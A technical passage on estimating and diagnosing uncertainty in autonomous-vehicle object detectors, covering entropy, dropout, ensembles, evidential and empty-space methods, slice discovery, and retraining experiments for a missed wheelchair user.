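Such low thresholds let in many false detections. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shows a scene in which lowering the threshold to 0.05 recovered missed objects but added false ones. Taylor and colleagues measured the trade-off with a large YOLOv8, without changing its parameters. On photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, they set a separate threshold for each kind of weather so that the detector missed at most 20% of objects.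 This produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. On another dataset, with thresholds set on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and reducing that to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. No vehicle could brake for that many false alarms, so a better threshold would not have made this detector usable at night.

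### Entropy and disagreement

A second opinion from another network adds information that no threshold can extract from one score. Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members, and member $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that a box contains a pedestrian. Their average is $\bar p$. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of a probability is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when $p$ is 0.5. The epistemic part of the usual decomposition is called the mutual information. It is the total entropy, $H(\bar p)$, minus the members' own average entropy:

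$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

The name comes from information theory. $I$ measures how much one would learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which member to consult. If all members give the same probability, the choice makes no difference, so $I$ is zero.

| Probabilities from five members | Average | Total entropy | Members' average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
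| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.396 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.647 | 0.439 | 0.208 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

In the second row, the four members at 0.95 or 0.05 each have an entropy of 0.199 and the member at 0.5 has 0.693, so the average is 0.297. Subtracting this from 0.693, the entropy of the average probability, leaves a disagreement of about 0.40. The average probability is the same in both rows, but every network in the first treats the image as ambiguous, while most in the second make confident predictions that contradict each other. This suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the image.

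The third and fourth rows do the same for the wheelchair user's 0.35. Both the total entropy and the disagreement are low in the last row, which would show a shared mistake if there were a person in that box.

### Dropout kept on at run time

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at every step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all units stay on after training, but in the mid-2010s Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving dropout on at run time approximates a Bayesian neural network. The vehicle passes the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, and treats the outputs as if they came from an ensemble. The method was attractive because it needs only one trained network, but Feng and colleagues report that it usually takes 10 to 50 passes.

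Dropout measures how much a prediction changes when parts of the network are missing. This is a rough substitute for the variance between retrained networks, and it can't reveal a bias that all the reduced versions of the network share.

In *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*, Catak, Yue and Ali (2021) applied the method to one YOLO detector and two versions of the SSD detector, with 20 passes per image. Each pass gives its own list of boxes, so they grouped boxes whose centres lay close together and measured how widely the corners in each group scattered. Across four image datasets, scatter was larger where detection was less accurate. However, a group requires at least three box centres within a set radius, so the method would normally discard an object detected in only two of the 20 passes, even though it is one of the least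 certain objects in the scene.

### Ensembles and the problem of matching boxes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles soon after dropout sampling appeared. Separately trained members can differ more than the thinned copies of one network that dropout produces. Their disagreement still does not capture shared bias or much of the dataset variance. Training time, memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of members, which is commonly five.

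Feng and colleagues compared the methods on one camera detector, RetinaNet, trained on about 70,000 frames from BDD100K, an American driving dataset. The learned variances in the table are extra outputs that predict noise, like those described earlier for distance estimates.

| Version of the detector | Mean average precision | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.6% | 22.0 |
| With learned variances | 28.5% | 15.0 |
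| With learned variances and ten dropout passes | 27.5% | 2.6 |
| With learned variances, ensemble of five | 29.2% | 6.1 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.6 metres between frames with the plain detector and 5.3 metres with the dropout version. A newer graphics card would run both faster, but the dropout version's repeated passes would still multiply the computation. Feng and colleagues concluded that the better uncertainty estimates did not justify the slowdown. They suggest that 70,000 frames of data had left little epistemic uncertainty to detect.

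The comparison is weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems. Its likelihood scores covered only detections that closely overlapped a real object of the right class, and its tests on other datasets covered only cars and people. It therefore included few of the rare or strange objects that ensembles are most useful for flagging.

Detectors are also harder to compare than classifiers because each one returns a list of boxes, possibly of a different length, and the boxes that refer to the same object have to be matched first. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) trained four lidar detectors on each of two datasets and matched their car detections. They went through the first detector's boxes in order of confidence and grouped each one with the unused box from each other detector that overlapped it most, provided that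 the intersection over union was at least 0.5. If a group had boxes from at least three of the four detectors, they averaged those boxes into one detection.

This rule removes false alarms, but it also removes much of the disagreement that an ensemble should show. It deletes a car that two members find and two miss, and any car that the first member misses, even if the other three find it. After matching, the ensemble's detections covered 86% of the labelled cars in KITTI but only 40% of those in nuScenes. The nuScenes figure includes every distant and hidden car, and the networks had completed only about half their usual training. These factors, rather than the rule, may explain many of the misses.

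The result also depends on how one treats members that report no box. Suppose two of five members score a pedestrian at 0.9 and three report nothing. Ignoring the three gives an average of 0.9 and mutual information of zero. Counting their scores as 0, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) does, gives an average of 0.36 and mutual information of 0.52. The second result is more useful for safety.

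Patel and Jung also count missing members as 0, and use one minus the average score to measure uncertainty about whether the object exists. This is easy to compute, but it can't distinguish ambiguity from disagreement. Three members at 0.9 and one missing give the same value, 0.325, as four members at 0.675. Thresholds on their uncertainty measures also rejected many correct detections. When wrong detections were limited to 1% of those accepted, even thresholds chosen for the conditions at hand kept a median of at most 33% of the correct detections.

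### Uncertainty about the box

A vehicle needs to know where a pedestrian is as well as whether one is present. A detector can be nearly certain that it has found a person and be a metre out on the position. Many designs therefore output a spread for each box coordinate alongside the estimate. When an ensemble does this, its two kinds of box uncertainty add up:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2$$

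Here $\mu_m$ is member $m$'s estimate, $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance it outputs and $\bar\mu$ is the average estimate. If five members place a pedestrian at 19.6, 19.8, 20.0, 20.2 and 20.4 metres, the disagreement term is 0.08. If each also outputs a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the noise term is 0.09. The total variance is 0.17, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 metres.

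Learning the spread takes some care. Meyer and Thakurdesai (2019), in *Learning an Uncertainty-Aware Object Detector for Autonomous Driving*, worked with a lidar detector that used the loss

$$\log 2\hat b+\frac{\lvert y-\hat y\rvert}{\hat b}$$

for each corner coordinate, where $y$ is the label, $\hat y$ the estimate and $\hat b$ the predicted spread. When the network reproduces a label exactly, the second term vanishes and the first falls without limit as $\hat b$ approaches zero. Training thus rewards absurd precision on memorised examples. Their remedy was to give each label a spread of its own, so that the loss is lowest when the predicted spread matches the label's. With 1.2 million lidar sweeps for training, this raised average precision from 61.9% to 64.8% on bikes and from 80.4% to 82.6% on pedestrians. They considered repeated sampling too slow for real-time driving and focused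 on aleatoric uncertainty.

In the RetinaNet comparison, estimates taken only from the scatter of overlapping boxes had an average likelihood penalty more than a hundred times that of learned variances. The learned variances also varied roughly as sensor noise should. For lidar, box uncertainty had a correlation of 0.55 with distance and 0.13 with how much of the car was hidden. For the camera, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.49.

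### Evidential outputs

Evidential methods try to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single pass. In the method of Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues, the network outputs two non-negative numbers for each class, evidence for it, $e$, and evidence against it, $\hat e$. The probability and the uncertainty are

$$p=\frac{e+1}{e+\hat e+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{e+\hat e+2}$$

With no evidence either way, $p$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 1. With 18 units of evidence on each side, $p$ is still 0.5 but $u$ falls to 0.05. At least in principle, $u$ can therefore separate an unfamiliar object from an ambiguous object of a familiar kind. The method treats each edge of a box similarly. YOLOv8 already spreads an edge's position over 16 bins, so the evidential version collects evidence for each bin and calculates the edge's uncertainty as 16 divided by the total evidence plus 16.

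The ordinary detector and the evidential detector were trained on the same KITTI images with the same settings. The box uncertainty was scored by how often a wrong detection had a higher uncertainty than a correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, ordinary | 91.0% | 6.1% | 17.8% |
| Average precision, evidential | 86.3% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
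| Wrong box ranked as less certain, ordinary (entropy) | 79.1% | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| Wrong box ranked as less certain, evidential (entropy) | 94.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Wrong box ranked as less certain, evidential (lack of evidence) | 93.1% | 95.3% | 93.5% |

The evidential detector was much better at spotting bad boxes, but it lost almost five points of accuracy on familiar data. Plain entropy worked better than the lack-of-evidence measure that motivates the method, so the benefit seems to come from the different training rather than from measuring ignorance successfully. On MUSES, the detector had a calibration error of only 0.001 even though its average precision was under 7%, which shows that a detector can be almost perfectly calibrated and still be almost useless. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues attribute part of the low error to scores that are slightly too cautious.

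A more basic problem is that the evidence is itself a network output, and training lowers it only for errors on the training images. It can therefore be high for an object unlike any in those images. The box uncertainty rose steadily when the researchers added noise to KITTI images, which is encouraging, but noisy images are both harder to read and unlike the training data. The test can't show which of these raised the uncertainty, and the researchers leave separating them to future work.

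A related approach lets a network assign belief to sets of classes, such as "medium or hard left turn". *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) used it on a racing car that slows down when the network's uncertainty about the next bend is high. The network classified 75.5% of test images correctly, against 67.9% for an ordinary network, a difference of 14 images out of 184. Its uncertainty was also clearly higher on images with fallen or randomly placed cones. The network sorted whole images into seven classes, so the problems of matching boxes and missing objects did not arise.

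### Distance and density in feature space

All the measures so far depend on what networks output. Another option is to ask whether the input resembles the training examples. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because a small shift of the camera changes nearly all of them. Engineers instead compare features, the numbers that the network computes in an inner layer before it makes its decision. Let $h$ be the feature vector for a new box, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the features for the training pedestrians. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

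$$d=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations an input's feature vector $h$ is from the mean, allowing for features that vary together. With a single feature that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 16 is at a distance of 3. Density methods instead estimate how dense the training examples are around $h$, for instance from the distance to the tenth nearest one. Computing the Mahalanobis distance takes one ordinary pass through the model and a little arithmetic, whereas a neighbour search also needs a stored set of examples.

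These methods target gaps in coverage and shifts in the operating domain. They can't detect a bad rule that applies to familiar objects, and a dark but typical pedestrian may be close to the average. The features also come from the same trained network, so if training taught it to ignore wheels because they didn't help it recognise pedestrians, a wheelchair user's features may look quite ordinary. A person in an unusual costume may be far from every training example and still get a correct label. A large distance is therefore a reason to look at a case, but it doesn't show that the detector was wrong.

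### Objects that never receive a score

The worst error a detector can make with a pedestrian is to miss them entirely. An alarm for low-confidence pedestrians would catch the wheelchair user detected at 0.35, but not another wheelchair user for whom the detector proposed no box. Taylor and colleagues write that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". Without a box, there is no score, entropy or box variance, and there are no features to compare.

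An object can drop out at several points. The threshold may remove its box, which is the easiest case because engineers can log the discarded boxes and look at them later. The detector may also delete the box as a duplicate. Detectors often produce several boxes for one object, so a standard step keeps the highest-scoring box and removes others that overlap it heavily. If a companion is pushing the wheelchair, this step might delete the wheelchair user's box because it overlaps the companion's. Finally, the network may produce no usable box at any score. Lowering the threshold can't recover such an object, which is why Taylor and colleagues flag miss limits that no threshold can meet.

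The objects a detector misses can far outnumber its false reports. Taylor and colleagues cite a study by Oksuz and colleagues of a detector trained on one driving dataset and tested on another. At its chosen threshold, 13% of its reports were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects. Someone who examined only the reports would have thought the detector fairly reliable.

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, address this by having the network estimate the chance that an area is empty. It outputs an intensity $\lambda$ at every pixel, which describes how densely objects are expected there. The probability that region $A$ contains no object centre is

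$$P(A\text{ is empty})=\exp\Big(-\int_A\lambda\Big)$$

If the expected number of pedestrians in the lane ahead is 0.05, there is a 95% chance that the lane is clear. A vehicle could slow down because of the remaining 5%, even though the model has predicted no box there. A second version also accounts for the size of objects, since part of a person can be in the lane while the centre of their box is outside it.

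One study tested calibration by placing 50 random regions on each image of German city streets. For regions of 1,000 pixels, the new model's calibration error was between 0.002 and 0.003 for object centres and between 0.07 and 0.11 for whole boxes. Two standard detectors had an error of 0.99, which probably reflects how the study had to derive a probability that the detectors do not supply. Multiplying many separate per-location probabilities drives the result towards zero, even for an empty road. The new model's low errors also need some caution, because small random regions are nearly always empty and a model that always answered "99% empty" would do well. But the new model's calibration plot stays close to the ideal line over the whole range of probabilities, which a constant answer could not achieve.

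The new detectors were less accurate at ordinary detection, with a mean average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with 57% and 59% for the standard ones. On its own, the method also captures only aleatoric uncertainty. If the network has never learned to respond to a certain kind of object, its intensity where that object appears will presumably be low, and the area will look empty and safe.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, instead trained a separate monitor, a small network that reads a frozen detector's inner layers and predicts whether the detector has missed anything in the frame. It adds less than a millisecond. On BDD100K with one standard detector, the monitor failed to flag 3% of the frames with a missed object, while a monitor that used only confidence scores failed to flag 17%. Most of that gain seems to come from a more sensitive setting, and the reported figures imply that about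 31% of the new monitor's alarms were false. On a measure that covers all settings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new monitor scored 0.716 and the confidence-based one 0.701. With a different detector on KITTI, the advantage was larger, at 0.912 against 0.854.

The monitor doesn't locate the missed object, so the vehicle can only respond with general caution. It also needs labelled mistakes to learn from, as does the error predictor of Lahlou and colleagues.

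### Confident errors on unfamiliar objects

Sometimes the detector produces a box for an unfamiliar object but gives it the wrong class and a high score. This can happen because the score depends on how strongly the features favour one class over the alternatives, not on whether training examples had similar features. If an odd object doubles the strength of the features that favour "traffic cone", the logit may rise from 2 to 4 and the score from 0.88 to 0.98, even though the object is now less like the training data.

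Disagreement between the members of an ensemble helps to measure uncertainty only when the members extrapolate differently from their training data. In large networks, this disagreement tends to shrink, an effect called epistemic collapse. Feature distance, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, might detect an unusual traffic cone, unless the network's features have discarded the details that make it unusual.

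Uncertainty scores can rank detections as well as before while a threshold set on them lets through more errors. Patel and Jung chose a threshold on nuScenes in clear weather so that wrong detections would make up at most 10% of the accepted ones in an average frame. The share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. The ranking had not got worse: the chance that a wrong detection ranked as less certain than a correct one was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. The share rose because wrong detections were more common and were spread differently over the frames. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so counting whole recordings is sounder than counting frames, but Patel and Jung had too few recordings to confirm the failure that way.

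Systems that request help only when they are uncertain share this weakness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, built a simulated vehicle that consults a larger model in the cloud when resolving an ambiguity would improve its planned path. The vehicle simulates several plausible versions of the scene and compares the resulting plans. This method halved unnecessary requests compared with asking at fixed intervals. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the onboard detector may misclassify or miss unknown objects. If the detector labels a person lying in the road as debris with a score of 0.98, the vehicle may have no other version of the scene to simulate and so may not request help.

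## Diagnosing low confidence on an important object

A fleet of test vehicles will record far more low confidence scores than anyone can investigate. Many of these scores will not affect the drive, such as a 0.35 for a car parked on a side street. The team therefore has to decide which ones are worth diagnosing.

### Which low scores matter

An object's importance depends on what would happen if the vehicle missed it. Czarnecki and Salay derive safety requirements for perception from a hazard analysis, which considers the crash risk that a wrong decision would create in each driving situation. By that standard, a big pothole is a safety concern, while slight roughness affects only comfort. The number of examples in the dataset doesn't change an object's importance. Wheelchair users are rare on the road as well as in the dataset, which lowers the expected number of crashes but doesn't reduce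 the danger to a wheelchair user in front of the car.

Most of the usual tools give little weight to small groups of objects, even important ones. Average precision counts every object of a class equally, so a group as small as wheelchair users barely affects it. Some programs that search for weaknesses also favour large groups over small ones. A team therefore has to write down which objects matter before it looks at any ranking.

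Timing matters too. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* ties the required confidence to the stopping distance in metres:

$$d=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}$$

Here $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the distance is 26 metres on dry asphalt ($f=0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f=0.25$). The detector has to be confident before the vehicle gets that close. If it gives a wheelchair user a score of 0.35 at 90 metres and 0.9 at 60 metres, the early low score is not a problem on either surface. A score that is still 0.35 at 40 metres on a wet road needs to be diagnosed.

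### Checking the label and the record

Diagnosis starts with the explanations that are easiest to check. An engineer opens the recording and confirms that there was a person, that the annotator's box is in the right place, and that its class matches the team's definition of a pedestrian. The engineer then checks the sensor record for poor exposure, dirt on the lens, missing lidar returns, and misalignment between camera and lidar. Neighbouring frames can help identify a sensor problem. If the same person scored 0.9 a moment earlier, before headlights dazzled the camera, the sensor is a more likely cause than the training data.

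The detector's intermediate results can also show where it lost the object. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, worked out how to do this for two common designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Such detectors propose regions that may contain objects, adjust the boxes, assign class scores and delete duplicates. An object can drop out in five ways:

- No proposed region covers it well enough.
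- A region covers it, but the adjustment moves the box off it.
- A box covers it, but the detector gives a high score to the wrong class.
- A box covers it, but no class scores above the threshold, so the detector treats it as background.
- A good box exists, but a badly placed box with a higher score suppresses it as a duplicate.

The detector drew a well-placed box around the wheelchair user but scored it 0.35. The box's placement rules out the first two possibilities, and the score rules out the fifth because it is below the threshold of 0.5. If a box in the same place scored above 0.5 as a cyclist, the engineers should go back to the definitions and labels. Otherwise the detector treated the person as background.

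Looking inside the model is useful because the final output can point to the wrong component. Miller and colleagues found that errors that look like bad box placement mostly came from the classifier. The mix of failures also differed between benchmark photographs and robots' own recordings, so a team can't rely on a published benchmark to identify which component is failing in its own system. This check identifies the component that failed, but it doesn't explain why training left it that way.

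### Would the view suffice for a person?

If people can recognise the wheelchair user in the same recording, the sensor data contained enough information. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay, Czarnecki et al., 2022) turns this idea into a testable requirement. About 2,000 people judged images of cars altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes of brightness. A measure of image quality scored each alteration from 0 (no visible harm) towards 1 (severe damage), and the experiments showed how large a change people tolerate. For frost the limit was 0.84, so a classifier's accuracy on frosted images within that limit should not fall below its normal level. Testing 13 classifiers against such requirements revealed failures that existing methods had missed.

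The figure of 0.84 applies to cars and frost, and can't be assumed to hold for wheelchair users in the dark. But a small version of the experiment is easy to run. Several people look at the recording, mixed in with recordings of empty road, and report what they see. They must not know beforehand what the recording shows, because a dark smudge is easy to see as a person once someone has pointed it out.

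The test is more informative when people can find the wheelchair user than when they can't. If they can't, the screen may be the cause, because the detector may receive lidar points or faint differences in brightness that a monitor doesn't show. The engineers can then conclude only that the view was too poor for people. In that case, a better sensor or a lower speed would probably help more than retraining.

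### Searching the training set

If people do recognise the wheelchair user, the next step is to check what relevant examples the detector was trained on. A search by label finds the 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes, but the useful number is how many different wheelchair users appear at night, at a similar distance and from a similar angle.

The type of wheelchair matters as well. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) describes wheelchairs as "not a visually uniform object class". A detector's training data may include many manual chairs pushed by a companion but hardly any powered ones.

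A search by features can find similar objects that the labels don't identify. The engineers take the detector's feature vector for the failing object and list its nearest neighbours in the training set. If nothing is close, the likely cause is a shortage of examples. If close neighbours have contradictory labels, the problem is probably in the labelling. If there are many close, well-labelled neighbours, a problem with the architecture or the training procedure becomes more likely. The search has the same weakness as feature distance. If the detector's features don't capture wheels, the nearest neighbours of a wheelchair user may be bollards and dark bushes.

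### Rare objects and hard objects

The last two steps check whether the object is hard or rare. An object is hard if the sensors capture it too poorly for any model to identify it confidently, and rare if the training set held few like it. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, links hard objects to aleatoric uncertainty and rare ones to epistemic uncertainty. It tests whether separating the two helps when choosing what to label.

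The Waymo researchers gave a lidar detector full labels for 10% of the training recordings and withheld the other labels. Each method could then choose 1,268 tracks (single objects followed through a recording) for labelling, about 3% of those remaining. The researchers used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a known rare group.

One method used five detectors with the same architecture but different starting parameters. It ranked objects by the variance of their five scores, counting the score as 0 when a detector missed the object. This finds hard objects as well as rare ones, so a second version kept only objects that had more than 200 lidar points and were less than 50 metres away.

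A third method measured rarity directly. For each detected object it took the detector's features, compressed them to 10 numbers and estimated how densely the known objects lie around that point. The estimate came from a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from a complicated distribution to a simple bell-shaped one. If the mapping turns the features $x$ into $z$, then

$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

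The last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space around $x$. The rareness score is $-\log p(x)$. For a single feature with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the mapping is $z=(x-10)/2$. An object at the mean scores 1.6, and an object at 16 scores 6.1.

After labelling, the researchers retrained the detector, using its own predictions as labels for the tracks that nobody had labelled.

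| Tracks chosen for labelling | Share of large vehicles among them | Average precision, all vehicles | Average precision, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4% | 35.0% |
| Random | 2.60% | 87.3% | 35.5% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.72% | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.61% | 88.6% | 47.8% |
| Low density | 30.60% | 88.2% | 48.3% |
| Every track in the dataset | – | 89.5% | 60.2% |

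Choosing tracks by ensemble disagreement found five times as many large vehicles as choosing at random, but the detector got no better at detecting them. Removing the hard objects did improve detection. Jiang and colleagues also used the withheld labels to choose tracks on which the detector was wrong or unsure. This gave 34.1%, slightly worse than adding no new labels.

The fairer baseline for large vehicles is 35.0%, because it includes the same self-labelling as the methods being compared. Random choice and plain disagreement seem to do harm when compared with 37.8%, the detector's score before it trained on its own predictions. The best result with this labelling budget, 57.1%, combined density with the filter, but it also used a stronger automatic labeller, which reached 41.9% without any new human labels. The study's headline gain of 30.97% is relative and seems to be measured from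 a baseline of 43.6% in one of its charts. The tables give no spread over repeated training runs, so the half-point difference between the last two methods is not evidence that one is better.

The study also reports that 16% of the labels were enough to match a fully labelled dataset when a box counts as correct at an intersection over union of 0.5. On large vehicles, the score was 61.2% with 16% of the labels and 60.2% with all of them. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, the score was lower with 16% of the labels, at 41.5% against 45.8%.

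### Do the two kinds overlap?

A wheelchair user on an unlit road is both rare and hard, and both properties depend on more than the person. A lidar with twice the resolution would return about twice as many points from the same truck, which could move it past the 200-point threshold. The Waymo researchers lowered that threshold to 10 for pedestrians. Hardness also depends on the model. Their stronger labeller combined five frames and tracked objects over time, and training on its labels raised the single-frame detector's score from 85.4% to 90.2% on all vehicles. Some vehicles that were ambiguous in one frame were presumably clear over five.

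The pedestrian results suggest the same overlap. For the 5% of pedestrians with the lowest density, Jiang and colleagues reported an average precision of 3.8% after adding random tracks and 6.0% after adding rare ones. A detector trained on every label reached only 11.1% on this group, compared with 75.7% on all pedestrians, which suggests that a shortage of labels wasn't the only problem. Many of these people were probably also hard to see, and some may not have been people, since the researchers found wrong labels among the rarest objects in the dataset.

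The filter also has a built-in advantage in this test. Large vehicles return more lidar points, so a 200-point minimum will favour them whether or not it removes ambiguity.

Most of these objections have a reasonable reply. Density alone did just as well on large vehicles, so the lidar rule can't explain the whole result. The study also treats rarity and difficulty as separate scales, so an object can be high on both. If the distinction is right, then with the sensors and detector fixed, labels for clearly visible rare objects should help and labels for hard ones should not, which is roughly what happened.

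This is enough to decide how to spend a labelling budget, but it is little help in assessing safety. The filter discards everything beyond 50 metres, which is less than the stopping distance at 48 km/h on a wet road. A team that used it to decide which failures to investigate would exclude people who are both rare and hard to see, including some the vehicle most needs to detect.

### Does the weakness recur across a slice?

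One low score could be a fluke, so engineers compare error rates on slices, subsets of the data that share a feature. Here they would compare wheelchair users and walkers, each by day and by night. If the detector misses both groups equally often at night, darkness is the most likely cause. If it misses wheelchair users by day as well, the lack of examples or a bad rule is more likely. This requires tags for wheelchairs and lighting, which most datasets lack.

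*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add the tags automatically. A safety expert lists the relevant features, CLIP (a model that matches images with text) tags each object, and a search program looks for combinations of features with high error. The program ranks groups of objects by size as well as error rate, so a tiny group can rank low however badly the detector handles it.

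Wrong tags dilute the result. If a share $p$ of the objects tagged as belonging to a slice really do belong, the observed error is

$$e_{\text{observed}}=p\,e_{\text{slice}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose a detector misses 50% of wheelchair users and 10% of everyone else, and 60% of the "wheelchair" tags are correct. The measured miss rate for people tagged as wheelchair users is then 34%. Engineers who know $p$, the fraction of "wheelchair" tags that are correct, from a hand-checked sample can recover the true 50% rate, provided that nearly all the other tags are correct and the detector's errors don't depend on the tagger's. The second condition is doubtful in the dark, where both may fail on the same people.

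In a test on celebrity portraits, a classifier often missed people wearing hats. The uncorrected search ranked hats combined with pale skin as the worst slice, but CLIP is poor at judging pale skin, and the corrected search dropped that slice. For women in hats, the true error was 69%, compared with an uncorrected estimate of 38% and a corrected one of 61%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to pedestrian detection. For a detector trained on BDD100K, one slice with 14% of the pedestrians had an estimated error of 22%, against about 6% overall. Before searching, they removed small pedestrians for three sensible reasons: neither people nor CLIP can tag them reliably, they are usually farther away and so less urgent, and size would otherwise dominate the search. However, this means the search can't find a weakness that affects only distant people.

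Other tools work without a list of features. They group similar-looking images with high error and leave people or a language model to describe what the images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often the resulting descriptions are right. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of everyday photographs and wrote down where they thought a model did badly. The researchers then collected new images matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

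Of 136 testable descriptions, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for a tool called Domino, 49% for one called PlaneSpot and 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. This is probably because the tools select for errors, so they can collect 20 missed trains in snow even if the model finds most trains in snow. All three people who saw the same group agreed on its meaning only a quarter of the time.

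Newer tools check their own suggestions. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes descriptions such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person", and a second model rates how well each object fits. The method keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the errors showed no steady trend. On a benchmark with slices defined by experts, the method reported 102 slices, and 74% matched one of the experts' slices. An older tool, HiBug2, reported 3,666 slices, and 36% matched. A test at the usual 5% level would pass about 180 of 3,666 candidates even if none were real.

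The 74% is probably optimistic for use on the road. A language model judged the matches, and every error outside the defined slices had been replaced with a correct answer, which left fewer errors to mislead the tools. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) similarly found that tools do better when a model has only one planted weakness, which is unrealistic. Newer tools include *VISLIX* (2025), which lets engineers explore a detector's failures interactively, and *CB-SLICE* (2026), which searches among the named concepts that certain networks use to reach a decision.

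The engineers should confirm the slice on new recordings that include both successes and failures, whichever tool suggested it, and they should count people rather than boxes. For wheelchair users at night, they may need to go out and make these recordings.

### Tests that separate the causes

By this point the engineers know that the label is sound, that people can see the wheelchair user, and that the detector performs badly on similar people. Czarnecki and Salay's four influences remain as possible causes: model class, capacity, training data and training procedure. Three retraining experiments help separate them.

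| Experiment | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the failing examples | The detector can't fit them | Model class or capacity |
| Add similar examples in steps | Error on the slice falls | Training data |
| Retrain with other seeds | Scores change a lot | Training procedure |

**Fitting the failing examples.** The engineers train a copy of the detector on the failing frames and see whether it learns to give the people in them high scores. If it doesn't, the architecture may be discarding information needed to detect them, for instance by shrinking the image until a distant person covers a single cell of the feature map. Contradictory labels or an unreadable view would produce the same result, so the engineers check for those first. The training run may also have been too short or badly tuned.

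A copy of the detector that fits the failing examples may only have memorised them, since a large network can memorise even randomly assigned labels. It might have learned, for example, that a certain lamp post means "pedestrian". A better test is to train the copy on half of the people in those examples and test it on the other half. If it fits the first half but still misses the second, it has enough capacity to store the examples but hasn't learned a rule that works for new people. The engineers should also mix the failing examples into the full training set, since a network that can learn 50 wheelchair users alone may not be able to learn them along with everything else.

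**Adding data in steps.** The engineers train the model on a quarter, a half and then all of the available training examples of wheelchair users, and measure its error each time on the same held-out people. If the error is still falling at the end, more examples would probably help. If it has levelled off, that suggests a cause that more examples of the same kind won't fix.

A flat curve doesn't rule out a data problem, because the added data may be poorly chosen. In the Waymo results, adding 1,268 random tracks raised average precision on large vehicles only from 35.0% to 35.5%, while adding the same number of well-chosen tracks raised it to 48.3%. The curve can also stay flat if the extra frames show the same few people, or if the extra recordings are from daytime and the model is weak only at night. A falling curve may reflect longer training rather than the added data, because a larger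 dataset means more training steps if the number of passes through it stays fixed.

**Changing the seed.** The engineers retrain several times on the same data with different seeds and compare the scores for each person, because average precision can stay the same while the model misses different people. If the wheelchair user scores 0.1 in one run and 0.8 in another, the score depends partly on chance in the training procedure. But a shortage of examples also makes results more sensitive to the seed, so this outcome doesn't rule out the data as a cause.

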